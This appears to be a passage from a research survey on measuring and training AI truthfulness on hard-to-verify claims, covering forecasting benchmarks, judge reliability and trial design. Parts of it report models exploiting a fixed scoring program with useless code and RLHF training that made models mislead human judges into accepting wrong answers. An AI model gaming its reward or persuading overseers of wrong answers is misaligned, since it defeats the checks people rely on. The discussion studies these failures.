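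The researchers excluded a sixth person's verdicts because that person agreed less with the others (0.49) than the others agreed among themselves (0.56). Excluding someone for this reason raises agreement whether that person was careless or was the only one who was right.

If three of five experts accept a claim, a model gets the best average Brier score against their verdicts by stating 60%. But 60% is the share of experts who accept the claim, which can be very different from the chance that it is true. A model trained on geologists' verdicts in 1930 would have learned to give continental drift a low probability. The spread of opinions is a better target when the question has no single answer, such as which of two essays is more enjoyable, because the evaluator then wants to know what people think.

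### Estimating each judge's reliability

Counting every expert equally ignores differences in skill. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating each judge's error rates without an answer key. They illustrated it with five anaesthetists' assessments of 45 patients. The method works in steps:

1. Take the most common verdict on each item as a provisional answer.
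2. Estimate each judge's error rates by comparing that judge's verdicts with the provisional answers.
3. Recalculate the probability of each possible answer, giving more weight to the judges who seem more reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

A simplified case shows how agreement can reveal skill. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal judge whether claims are true, each is equally reliable on true and false claims, and their errors are independent. If two judges are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then

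2 × (their rate of agreement) − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Say Ana agrees with Ben on 58% of claims and with Cal on 58%, while Ben and Cal agree on 52%. The left side is then 0.16 for each pair that includes Ana and 0.04 for Ben and Cal. For Ana, (2p − 1)² is 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so she is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 60% each for Ben and Cal. If only Ana accepts a claim that started with even odds, the odds that it is true are 9 × (2/3)² = 4 to 1, even though the other two outvote her.

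The equations would fit equally well if Ana were right 10% of the time and the other two 40%, so the method has to assume that judges do better than chance. It also assumes that their errors are independent, which is a bigger problem. Suppose Ben and Cal rely on the same encyclopedia and now agree on 90% of claims, although each is still right 60% of the time. Ana still agrees with each of them on 58% of claims. The formula now gives Ben and Cal an accuracy of 95% and Ana 59%, so the best judge looks like the worst. Experts who learned from the same textbooks may have the same problem, so the method is least trustworthy when a whole field is mistaken. Later versions try to account for related errors, but they need extra assumptions about which judges influence one another.

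### Setting disputed questions aside

Many evaluators drop disputed questions, as Haas and colleagues did. This loses many hard-to-verify claims and removes more questions from some subjects than from others. Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can reproduce an answer. Among the questions that failed the initial check, reviewers judged more than 92% of the problem statements in mathematics and biology valid, but were unsure about roughly 70% of those in engineering and the humanities. A model's score on the certified questions therefore shows little about its judgement in engineering and the humanities.

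A better approach is to keep the disputed questions as a separate set. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) did this for fact-checking datasets. The researchers used four language models to flag suspicious items, checked those items by hand, and published a corrected set called ClearFacts and an ambiguous set called GrayFacts. An evaluator with two such sets can check whether the disputed questions could change a conclusion. If one model leads another by 20 right answers on 900 clear questions, the other can overtake it only by getting over 20 more right than it does on the 100 disputed ones.

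Some questions will never have a reference answer, such as whether Germany should keep its constitutional limit on public debt. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, argues that nobody has a privileged standpoint for certifying the right reasoning on such questions. He instead proposes rules of procedure, such as applying the same standards to sources on every side. Evaluators can partly test for this without a reference answer. In one experiment Loi reports, GPT-6 Sol rated the strength of a national-security argument at 0.36 when it was attributed to the anti-war group CODEPINK and at 0.64 when the same text was attributed to College Republicans. It rated a civil-rights argument nearly the same under either attribution. A model that passed such a test would be more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate.

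### Scoring whether a model reports the conflict

Evaluators can also ask whether an answer acknowledges that the evidence conflicts. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, June 2026) measures this. Like SAFE, it checks an answer claim by claim, but a language model compares each claim with every source document separately and labels the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it.

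The method gives two scores, and lower is better for both. The first is the share of claims in conflict. The second is the fraction of documents that contradict a claim, out of those that support or contradict it, averaged over the claims. Suppose two documents recommend vaccination for everyone and two list medical exceptions. The claim that everyone should get vaccinated is in conflict and scores 0.5 on the second measure. The claim that most people should, except those with certain allergies, is not in conflict, because a document that supports part of a claim counts as supporting it.

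Liu and colleagues tested the detection step on 2,293 labeled examples, and it matched the labels 93% of the time. They then examined 50 of the mismatches and traced 28 to wrong or outdated labels, so the step's true accuracy is probably higher than 93%.

In another experiment, three models wrote short reports on 100 subjects using documents that disagreed. More than half the claims were in conflict. Detailed instructions to hedge and mention disagreements hardly helped. The share of conflicting claims fell from 51% to 50% for GPT-5.4 Mini and rose from 54% to 56% for Qwen3-32B. These results may be partly due to the scoring method. If a report attributes opposite views to two different sources, the method can split this balanced account into two one-sided claims and count both as conflicts.

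Telling a model about the conflicts can also improve its answers. On the two-option version of TruthfulQA, four models answered with the help of web pages, received the conflict labels for their answers, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 points, and was 0.8 to 2.2 points higher than with a prompt that only asked for care with the evidence. Liu and colleagues didn't test a second attempt without the conflict labels, so some of the gain may come from having another try.

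The method treats all documents alike, so a conspiracy website can make a well-established fact count as disputed. One model changed a correct answer to a wrong one because several official-looking pages seemed to say that chewing gum is illegal in Singapore. The law actually restricts importing and selling it. In a small trial, first asking a model to rate each document's trustworthiness raised accuracy by less than 0.2 points. An answer so vague that no document contradicts it can also get a perfect score. The scores therefore measure how an answer handles disagreement among its sources, and an evaluator still needs to check separately whether the answer is right.

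## How can claims be scored before anyone can check them?

An evaluator can correct a mistaken answer key only if someone can find the right answer, which nobody can do yet for a forecast or an untested hypothesis. Researchers have tried waiting for the outcome, testing judges on questions whose answers the researchers know but hide from the judges, and looking for signs of truth in the pattern of a model's answers.

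### Training and testing on what happens next

A model can state a probability now and receive a Brier score once the outcome is known. The wait makes training difficult, and the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes rewards from real outcomes as sparse and delayed.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, avoided waiting for outcomes by asking a model to predict events that had already happened but were too recent to appear in its training text. They had one language model write questions from about 248,000 news articles and another check them. A typical question, from their later test period, asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. Each question specifies a date, the source that will settle the question and the form the answer should take.

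More than 40% of the questions that passed the first checks contained the answer in their wording. Training on the uncorrected questions made the model worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to look for hints. About 52,000 questions remained after repairs and filtering.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on these and tested it on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, taken from different news outlets. Its Brier score was better than that of GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 15 times its size. The same training improved accuracy as well as calibration, raising the accuracy of another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by 25 percentage points.

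They first tried RLCR, the calibration reward from Damani and colleagues, but the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. Under RLCR, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns very little reward, only 0.0025 on average. Adding an extra point for a right answer raises that average to 0.0525, and the model still does best by reporting its confidence honestly. With this change, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of samples, and accuracy improved.

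When a model is tested on past events, the answer can leak. The model may have seen it in training, or a search tool may return a page that was updated after the event. Chandak and colleagues therefore used a fixed news archive and gave the model only articles published at least a month before each outcome. The survey recommends also testing on questions that were still open when training ended.

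*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) asks models to forecast events in simulated worlds, so the answers are not on the web. Its developers privately store the state of a game and replay it from that point to settle each question. Repeated replays also show how often an event follows from the same starting point. A real election happens only once, so its result can't show whether 70% was the right forecast. But a model that forecasts games well may not forecast real elections well.

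Real-world benchmarks mostly use questions whose answers somebody will soon publish. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) gives examples from ForecastBench, a widely used benchmark that keeps adding new questions. One is whether a French weather station will be warmer on 6 September 2026 than a week earlier, and another is whether SpaceX will launch more than 14 times in August. These questions are good tests of judgement under uncertainty, but they are very different from the question of whether a drug target is promising.

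Published scores also go out of date quickly. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists ForecastBench results from 2024, when superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) had a Brier score of 0.096. The general public scored 0.121, and the best model scored 0.122 even though it had access to the crowd's forecasts. The models tested are now two years old, so these figures are a poor guide to how current models compare with people.

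Scientific claims can be settled in the same way if someone is about to run the experiment. Before Camerer and colleagues ran 21 social science replications, other researchers bet on the results. Their bets implied that about 63% would succeed, and 62% did. A model could forecast the results of similar projects, or results that a laboratory has recorded but not published, because it would be much less likely to have already seen them.

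### Easy claims and vague claims

A model that chooses its own claims can get an excellent score by choosing easy ones. The table shows three imaginary, perfectly calibrated models, each giving the probability that its claims are true.

| Claims | Uncertainty | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions, half given 80% and half 20% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Near-certain truths, all given 99% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
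| Near-certain truths given 99% and near-certain falsehoods given 1%, in equal numbers | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The model that attempted hard questions has by far the worst Brier score. Reporting resolution is enough to detect the model that listed only obvious truths, since its probabilities didn't separate true claims from false ones, but not the model in the bottom row. That model could list the claims that the Sun will rise tomorrow and that the Moon will not explode, then add their opposites with a probability of 1%, and its resolution would be close to the maximum.

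To fix this, someone else can choose the questions, or the score can allow for difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains how ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty. For some questions, the benchmark estimates difficulty from the results of all the forecasters who answered. It subtracts this estimate from the Brier score and adds back the average difficulty. Suppose the average is 0.15, the hard questions have a difficulty of 0.25 and the easy ones 0.01. The model with the hard questions then gets 0.16 − 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.06, and the other two get 0.15. This works only for questions that several forecasters have answered, so it can't estimate the difficulty of a claim that one model has just invented.

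High resolution isn't enough without calibration either. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) warns that a forecaster can score well while being overconfident. Suppose two forecasters predict events, half of which happen. One always says 100% or 0% and is right 85% of the time. The other always says 70% or 30%, and the events happen at exactly those rates. The overconfident forecaster has the better Brier score (0.15 against 0.21). But someone who buys no insurance because that forecaster is 100% sure there will be no loss will suffer an uninsured loss about one time in seven.

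Vague claims are also hard to score. "This treatment may help some patients" is almost impossible to refute, so a model loses nothing by saying it. Chandak and colleagues avoid such claims by fixing the source and date in advance, but this also excludes questions that nobody knows how to state precisely.

### Paying now and correcting later

Reddy M and Karmakar propose a way to train models on claims that take a long time to settle. The model states claims and gives each one a probability. A separate scoring program immediately estimates how each claim will turn out, and the model's reward depends on that estimate. Later, when the outcomes of some claims are known, the developers retrain the scoring program on them to keep it accurate.

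They tested the idea on computer programs, where running the code gives the true result immediately. In the most realistic experiment, they trained a small language model for 400 steps to write Python, using four sources of reward. The scores below are averages over the last 25 steps.

| Source of reward | Score from the scoring program | Real score from running the code |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring program, never updated | 0.615 | 0.063 |
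| Scoring program, updated with a language model's judgements | 0.530 | 0.288 |
| Scoring program, updated by running 10% of the code | 0.528 | 0.397 |
| Running all the code | 0.460 | 0.460 |

When trained with the fixed scoring program, the model learned to write very short, useless programs that scored highly. Using occasional real results prevented most of this and worked better than using another model's opinions. Each method was run only once, however, and even the run that used real results throughout finished well below its best score of 0.687, so training was unstable.

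They also tested whether such rewards encourage safe, bland claims. They used a simple statistical program that estimated the chance that a piece of code would pass at least two of eight tests, and retrained it on settled results for twelve rounds. Its reliability figure, which measures miscalibration, fell by 40%, from 0.0064 to 0.0039, and its resolution rose by 98%, from 0.051 to 0.101. In a larger repeat, resolution rose by 70%.

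The claims therefore became sharper, but the researchers had chosen what the program had to estimate. They acknowledge that a model that chose its own claims might still pick easy ones. They say the solution is to score resolution explicitly, but the Sun and Moon example shows that this is not always enough.

Reddy M and Karmakar registered ten predictions before the larger repeat. By their own table, five passed, one passed in part, three failed, and one had a faulty test. They had also planned to use the gap between estimated and real results to detect when the model was exploiting the scoring program, but in the Python experiment the gap was almost unrelated to exploitation (a rank correlation of 0.06). Settling scientific claims by later replication remains a proposal. A replication might take two years, during which the model would be training on uncorrected estimates.

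### Hiding the answer from the judge

Another approach is to test a method on questions that experts can answer but the judges can't. Researchers call this sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts who judge it and that of the experts. The non-experts give their verdicts without seeing the experts' answers, and the researchers then compare the two.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate as a way to judge answers in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models that had read a long story argued for different answers to a question about it, and people who had not read the story chose between the answers. These judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate.

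The judges in this experiment hadn't read the story, and quotations from it can make up for that. Quotations may help less when a judge lacks expertise, since someone who doesn't understand virology may learn little from a quoted virology paper. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found a similar difference with language models as judges. When the judge was missing a text, it did better with debate than when answering alone, but results were mixed on other tasks.

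Researchers can also use hidden answers to detect when training has made a model more persuasive but no more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people had a few minutes per question to judge answers that a model gave before and after training on human approval. They accepted more of the answers given after training, but those answers were not correct more often. On questions about long texts, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points.

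Choosing among many answers is enough to produce this effect, even without further training. Reddy M and Karmakar had one language model write up to 48 programs per problem, without asking it for deceptive code, and had other models judge the programs without running them. The correct answers, hidden from the judges, were whether the programs passed their tests. When the weaker judge chose between two programs, its choices were 84% as good as the best ones available. When it chose from 32, this fell to 73%. A stronger judge went from 86% to 82%, a difference that could be chance. In 13% of the problems where the programs differed in quality, the weaker judge gave a rating of 0.8 or more to at least one program that passed at most a fifth of its tests.

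Researchers should therefore test the judge on questions whose answers are hidden, under the same pressure as in training, with a model producing many candidates and keeping those the judge rates highly. Even then, the results only suggest how the judge will do on questions without known answers. Questions that experts can answer today may differ from open ones in ways that affect the judge. For instance, debaters can cite settled evidence on the answered questions.

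### Mutual predictability

Some methods need no answers at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for the set of true-or-false labels that a model finds easiest to predict from one another. For claims x₁ to xₙ with labels y₁ to yₙ, they calculate

Mutual predictability = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other claims and their labels)

where P is the probability that a pretrained model gives to the label. The sum is always negative or zero, and values closer to zero are better. If the labels follow one clear idea, such as "arithmetically correct", the model can predict each from the rest.

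Giving every claim the same label would also make the labels easy to predict, so the method subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one sum as true. The search starts by labeling a few claims at random, usually eight. It then picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, repairs any contradictions, and usually keeps the change only if the total score improves. Finally, the researchers train the model on the labels it produced.

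On TruthfulQA, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way was 90.9% accurate, compared with 92.0% for one trained on the true labels. On school mathematics, a smaller Llama model scored 77.0%, compared with 78.1% when trained on the true labels. The researchers thought this was "too good to be true", so they deleted the true labels from their files and reran the experiment, and one of them repeated it with different code.

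They also tested the method on a task with a hidden answer, deciding which of two blog posts a man had written. The answer key came from what the bloggers had said about themselves. Five people averaged 60% accuracy, while the method reached 80%, as high as training on the true labels, so it can evidently go beyond what its human supervisors know.

But the method can't go beyond what the model has already learned. In one test, the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than chance because nothing the model had learned about good poems pointed to that rule. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason, which is that such methods succeed when the pretrained model already approximates the process that generates the right answers well. TruthfulQA meets this condition well because corrections of the misconceptions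 it tests are widespread on the web.

### Predictable changes of mind

People who reason well can't predict which way their next piece of evidence will move them. If they could, they should have moved already. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this principle into a test. They record the model's probability before and after it reasons about a question, and then fit a line across many questions:

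Change in probability = M × starting probability + constant

M, the slope of the change in a model's belief against its starting belief, should be zero. Suppose a model tends to move from 80% to 84% on some claims and from 20% to 16% on others. The changes differ by 0.08 and the starting beliefs by 0.60, so M is 0.08/0.60, or about 0.13. This means reasoning mostly strengthens whatever the model believed at the start.

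The researchers tested six models on forecasts, opinions from a debating forum and decisions to accept or reject scientific papers. When the models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. It averaged 0.04 per step for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for opinions. Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall. Another language model estimated the probabilities from the written reasoning, so M measures what the models expressed in words.

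For forecasts, values of M further from zero were associated with worse Brier scores. At M = 0, the average score was slightly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%, and at M = 0.04 it was worse than 0.25. The study did not show this link for papers, and He and colleagues attribute its absence to noisy acceptance decisions. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* nevertheless says that the measure predicts performance on both academic review and forecasting.

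A model that never revises its probabilities gets a perfect score of M = 0, however wrong those probabilities are. A positive M can also result from an improvement. If claims that a model first rates 60% likely turn out true 80% of the time, reasoning that raises its estimate to 80% makes it more accurate but also makes M positive. The test therefore needs calibrated initial probabilities, and nobody can confirm that they are calibrated without knowing which claims are true.

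### Related questions

A model that understands a fact should also get related facts right and keep its answer under mild pressure. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a model on 995 questions it had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Accuracy fell to 33.8% when they added misleading context, such as other speakers agreeing on a different answer. Repeating a question is therefore a weak test of whether a model will keep its answer under pressure.

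They then scored each fact by how often the model correctly answered the question about it and roughly eight related questions. When imaginary peers gave wrong answers, one Qwen model's accuracy fell by 16 points on the highest-scoring 35% of facts and by 26 points on the lowest-scoring 35%. Calculating this score requires known answers to the related questions, so it helps only when a hard claim is related to others that someone can check.

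Forecasts can be checked for consistency before their outcomes are known. If a model gives an event a 30% chance of happening by 2027 and a 20% chance by 2028, at least one figure is wrong, because anything that happens by 2027 has also happened by 2028. Chandak and colleagues used checks like this on questions running to 2028. One of their measures is the guaranteed profit a trader could make by betting against the contradictions, and training on past news improved this measure by 44%. A model that gave every event a 50% chance would pass the deadline check, so the result is useful mainly because the trained model also forecasts better on questions with known outcomes.

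### Judges who disagree

If two judges give different verdicts on the same answer, they can't both be right. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to whole tests. The method counts how often each judge gives each verdict, then checks whether any possible answer key would let all the judges meet a required standard. If none would, at least one judge doesn't meet it.

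In one example, two graders, GPT-4 and a group of people, compared the same 25 pairs of chatbot answers. One grader preferred answer A 5 times and answer B 10 times, and called 10 ties. The other preferred A 4 times and B 18 times, and called 3 ties. Suppose both graders were right on more than two-thirds of the pairs in each true category (A better, B better or tie). One grader chose A only 4 times, and 4 is two-thirds of 6, so A was truly better in at most 5 pairs. By the same reasoning, there were at most 4 true ties (from the 3 verdicts) and B was truly better in at most 14 pairs (from the other grader's 10). That makes at most 23 pairs, but there were 25, so at least one grader must have been right two-thirds of the time or less in some category.

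Corrada-Emmanuel makes a stronger claim, that the counts rule out both graders being over 50% right in every category. This is wrong, because if the answer key had 6 As, 15 Bs and 4 ties, both graders could have been at least two-thirds right in each category. The principle holds, but the alarm is less sensitive than the paper suggests.

The alarm can't identify which judge is bad, or tell a bad judge from a badly designed test. It also works only when the judges disagree. As Corrada-Emmanuel points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025), if the judges agree completely, no evaluation of them can be ruled out, including the one in which they are all wrong.

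### How a consistent set of falsehoods passes

Consider a model trained only on text from before 1931, when most geologists rejected continental drift. It reads four claims:

1. The continents have always been where they are now.
2. Land bridges, since sunk, once joined Africa to South America.
3. Matching fossils on both sides of the Atlantic come from animals that crossed those bridges.
4. Wegener's theory of moving continents is wrong.

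Suppose the model labels all four true and can predict each label from the other three with a probability of 0.9. Mutual predictability is then 4 × ln 0.9 = −0.42. Correcting only the first label gives it a probability of 0.1, because it now clashes with the rest, and lowers the other three to 0.7 each. The total drops to −3.37, so a search that changes one label at a time would probably undo the correction. Reversing all four labels would make them consistent again, but this model's training data contains much less text in favour of drift, so the model might predict each label with a probability of only 0.7. The total would then be −1.43, which is still lower than the false set's −0.42.

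The other tests would not catch the error. The four claims don't contradict one another. A model that stays certain of them has an M of zero. It gives matching answers to related questions about land bridges, and it keeps those answers when someone mentions Wegener. If the judges are models trained on the same text, they all agree and don't flag the error. These tests can expose incoherent beliefs in a model, but geologists' error was exposed by new evidence, notably measurements of the sea floor.

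### Does training on one sign of truth improve the others?

If all these measures reflected one underlying ability, training on any of them should improve the rest. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* is the most direct test of this. It lists seven ways in which a model can fail to seek the truth:

| Failure | How the study measured it |
|---|---|
| Hiding confusion behind technical detail | A language-model judge that uses debate |
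| Avoiding conclusions that might offend | The same judge |
| Repeating common wisdom | The same judge |
| Confirmation bias | Whether changes of mind are predictable |
| Sycophancy within the reasoning | Whether a user's support for a false answer makes the model overlook objections |
| Inconsistent beliefs | Mutual predictability, extended to free text |
| Claims too vague to refute | Whether an answer helps another model predict web search results |

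The measure of vagueness failed. Different predictor models disagreed about which answers were helpful, and the results did not correlate with the models' ranking on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Mutual predictability correlated strongly with that ranking, but this is limited support because the votes record which answers people like, and people can like a wrong answer. The debate-based judge had a correlation of about 0.6 with human ratings.

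The researchers trained a model on forecasting questions with known outcomes, using the Brier score as the reward. Its calibration and resolution both improved on new questions of the same kind. Training it to imitate examples instead improved resolution less and made calibration worse.

Gains on one measure rarely carried over to another. In about half of the results, the other measure stayed the same or got worse, which is close to what chance alone would produce if training had no real effect on other measures. No setup that trained on a different measure improved forecast accuracy.

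There were exceptions. Training for consistency on conceptual questions reduced confusion on them, and training on forecasting outcomes made forecasts more consistent. Brier training also made the model more willing to reach conclusions that might offend. The largest gains on unfamiliar subjects and measures came from rewarding a model for mentioning considerations that people had raised in their own answers, without penalising it for adding others. The researchers thought this mostly improved the model's brainstorming and did not obviously improve its judgement. Adding Brier training afterwards worked poorly.

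They also tested whether system prompts (standing instructions to a model) that improved accuracy on forecasting also improved it on academic review, averaging each prompt's results over about ten models. They found no correlation between the two. But the average Brier score on forecasts ranged only from 0.215 to 0.235 across prompts, so there was little variation in which a correlation could appear. Academic review decisions are also noisy. He et al. cite an experiment in which two committees judged the same papers independently, and their decisions had a correlation of only 0.58.

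The researchers say their study sets the stage for later work and is not conclusive. They also say it is unclear whether their judge's ratings would still match people's once models were trained to score well with it. Their results give reason to doubt that truth-seeking is one skill, but they don't rule out transfer from larger or more varied training.

### From checkable to uncheckable claims

Later and parallel work has produced more encouraging results for calibration than for accuracy. Chandak and colleagues found that training on news forecasts also improved calibration on SimpleQA and on two sets of difficult academic questions, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. *CALIBER* (2026) reports that calibration training on mathematics carried over to GPQA and to the trivia set TriviaQA. It treats SimpleQA separately, as a more extreme change of subject.

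Whether calibration carries over to a new subject can depend on the reward used in training. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), researchers trained a model on trivia and tested it on school mathematics. Before training, its calibration error on mathematics was 32%, or 22% if it reasoned first. Training with a Brier reward left the error at 33%, although it greatly improved calibration on trivia. A reward based on entropy, which measures how spread out a set of possibilities is, reduced the error to 3%.

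Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether methods for hard questions still work under more realistic conditions. Some methods used no labels, and another learned from easy labelled questions about which of two numbers is larger, but none was reliable. On political statements from PolitiFact, nearly all the methods sorted claims more by political leaning than by truth, even when the prompt asked about truth. When the researchers mixed mathematics with political value judgements that have no correct answer, the methods were about as confident on both.

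With a 70-billion-parameter model, the method trained on comparing numbers transferred fairly well to telling malicious computer commands from safe ones. It scored a randomly chosen safe command above a malicious one 87% of the time, compared with 67% for an 8-billion-parameter model. The study didn't cover methods that retrain the whole model, which might do better.

All of these experiments had to be scored on questions with known answers, so their results apply most safely to claims that resemble those questions. Better calibration on next month's news is decent evidence of better calibration on the following month's, weaker evidence about a clinical trial that will report in five years, and very little evidence about a dispute that no experiment is likely to settle. Canavan and colleagues had the answers, so they could see that their methods were sorting claims by politics. A developer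 using the same methods on claims without known answers might not notice the problem.

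## How should a trial of such an objective be run?

A trial has to separate the effect of an objective from everything else that changes when a developer trains a model. Suppose a developer hopes to improve accuracy on hard-to-verify claims by making a model rely more on primary sources. The objective has two parts, a new loss term and a training set with more primary sources. The trial below tests both parts, and with small changes it would also test a calibration reward.

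### Five versions of the model

The developer trains five versions from the same starting model, with the same amount of text, computing power and number of training steps.

| Version | Training documents | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Ordinary mix | Ordinary |
| Loss term only | Ordinary mix | Ordinary plus the new term |
| Documents only | More original records | Ordinary |
| Both | More original records | Ordinary plus the new term |
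| Shuffled labels | More original records | Ordinary plus the new term, with source labels assigned to documents at random |

For an objective used in reinforcement learning, the control would be a model trained on the same questions with the plain right-or-wrong reward.

A trial might find that the control gets 60.0% of the questions right, the loss term alone gives 60.3%, the documents alone give 62.0%, and both together give 62.3%. A developer who trained only the control and the combined version would see a gain of 2.3 points and might credit the loss term, which added only 0.3 points. A term with no gradient, like the one in Empirical Distrust, would add nothing.

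The version with shuffled labels is a placebo. Its loss term uses the same labels, but they no longer match the documents. If this version does as well as the one with correct labels, the gain can't come from information about sources.

Random rewards, used as a placebo, sometimes improve a model's score. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, report that they raised a model's score on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same benchmark but not Llama 3.1 8B, and attributes the difference to the Qwen model having already seen the benchmark's questions. The placebo did not help in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), where software agents solved 30.9% of their tasks when trained with random extra rewards, 31.0% with no extra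 rewards and 33.2% with the real ones. This makes it more believable that the real rewards caused the 2.2-point gain.

### Training each version several times

Training also involves chance. A number called the seed determines, among other things, the order in which a model sees its training text. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. They had already spent weeks interpreting score differences between training sets, and all of those differences were smaller than the 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs. The check overturned five conclusions they had written down.

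The number of runs that each version needs is roughly

2 × (2.8 × s / g)²

where s is the standard deviation between runs and g is the gain the developer wants to detect. The 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of that size at the usual 5% significance level. For a standard deviation of 5 points, Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, gives 16 runs for a 5-point gain, 44 for 3 points and about 99 for 2 points. If the standard deviation were only 1 point, the formula would give four runs for a 2-point gain, though five or six would be safer because so few runs give a poor estimate of the spread.

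Training a large model 99 times is impractical. A developer can first measure the spread between runs on smaller models, but an estimate from two or three runs is unreliable. In the Greek experiment, for example, the standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7. With one run per version, a developer can learn whether two particular models differ, but not whether the objective caused the difference.

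### Four groups of questions

The question set needs four groups:

- **Agreement questions**, on which the authoritative and primary sources give the same answer.
- **Authority-right questions**, on which they differ and the authoritative source is right. For instance, a weather station's logbook shows a record temperature that the national weather service rejected because the thermometer was faulty.
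- **Primary-right questions**, on which they differ and the primary source is right. An encyclopedia might have swapped two digits in the length of a bridge that the engineers' survey gives correctly.
- **Disputed questions**, which nobody can settle yet.

A conflict question on which both sources are wrong can count towards overall accuracy, but it belongs in neither conflict group.

The developer should report each group separately because the mix of questions can determine whether overall accuracy rises or falls. Suppose training raises accuracy from 20% to 60% on primary-right questions and lowers it from 90% to 60% on authority-right ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, accuracy on conflict questions rises by 5 points. If authorities are right on 70% of the conflict questions people ask, accuracy on those questions falls by 9 points.

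For each conflict question, the prompt should include extracts from both sources, in varying order. The developer can swap the sources' names and ask again to measure how much the name alone affects the answer. The extracts could also vary in style. Zhu and colleagues, for example, created false documents in four styles, from research paper to social media post. A separate round without extracts would show whether training had changed what the model can recall.

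### Settling conflict questions without using either source as the key

Zhu and colleagues checked their false conclusions against authoritative sources to confirm that they were false. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a trial of source preference can't do the same, because if the answer key always follows the authority, there are no questions where the primary source is right and the authority is wrong.

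The answer therefore has to come from other evidence. Sometimes a later event or a larger study has settled the matter. Sometimes the developer can pay for a new measurement, such as a fresh survey of the bridge. For the rest, a panel of specialists could work like this:

1. The developer collects conflicts by a fixed rule before anyone knows which side is right. One rule would be to take every case in which a health agency's page gives a different figure from the trial report it cites. A list of famous institutional mistakes would contain far too many primary-right questions.
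2. An assistant removes the names of both sources and adds all other relevant evidence, including later studies and failed attempts to repeat the result.
3. At least three specialists judge each question independently, without seeing any model's answers, and state how sure they are.
4. A question gets a reference answer only if every specialist is at least 90% sure of the same one. Otherwise it goes into the disputed group.
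5. The developer mixes in some questions that new measurements have already settled, without telling the specialists which ones. The panel's mistakes on these give an estimate of its error rate.

Specialists will recognise some well-known documents even without the names, so the procedure only reduces their bias towards one kind of source. The 90% rule also tends to select easier conflicts. A gain on the settled questions is therefore weaker evidence about the disputed ones. The developer can't mark answers to the disputed questions for accuracy, but can check whether a model reports the dispute and store its probabilities in case new evidence later settles some of them.

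### How many questions the trial needs

All versions answer the same questions, which makes the comparison more efficient. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that a question two models both get right, or both get wrong, carries no information about which is better. Only the questions that exactly one of them gets right count. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a standard formula, which for small gains is approximately

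Number of questions = 2.8² × d / g²

where d is the share of questions that exactly one model gets right and g is the gain to detect. If the models differ in this way on 12% of questions and the developer wants to detect a 2-point gain, the trial needs 7.85 × 0.12 / 0.0004, or about 2,350 questions. Exactly one model would be right on about 282 of them. A 2-point gain would mean that the trained model was right on about 164 of these and the control on 118.

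Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would waste much of this advantage. On 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the unpaired formula typically required about twice as many questions as the paired one. It is also easy to plan for too few questions. For two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3 between their results, the trial needs 1,028 questions, but three widely used methods give 515 if the user applies a common correction for pairing to their output.

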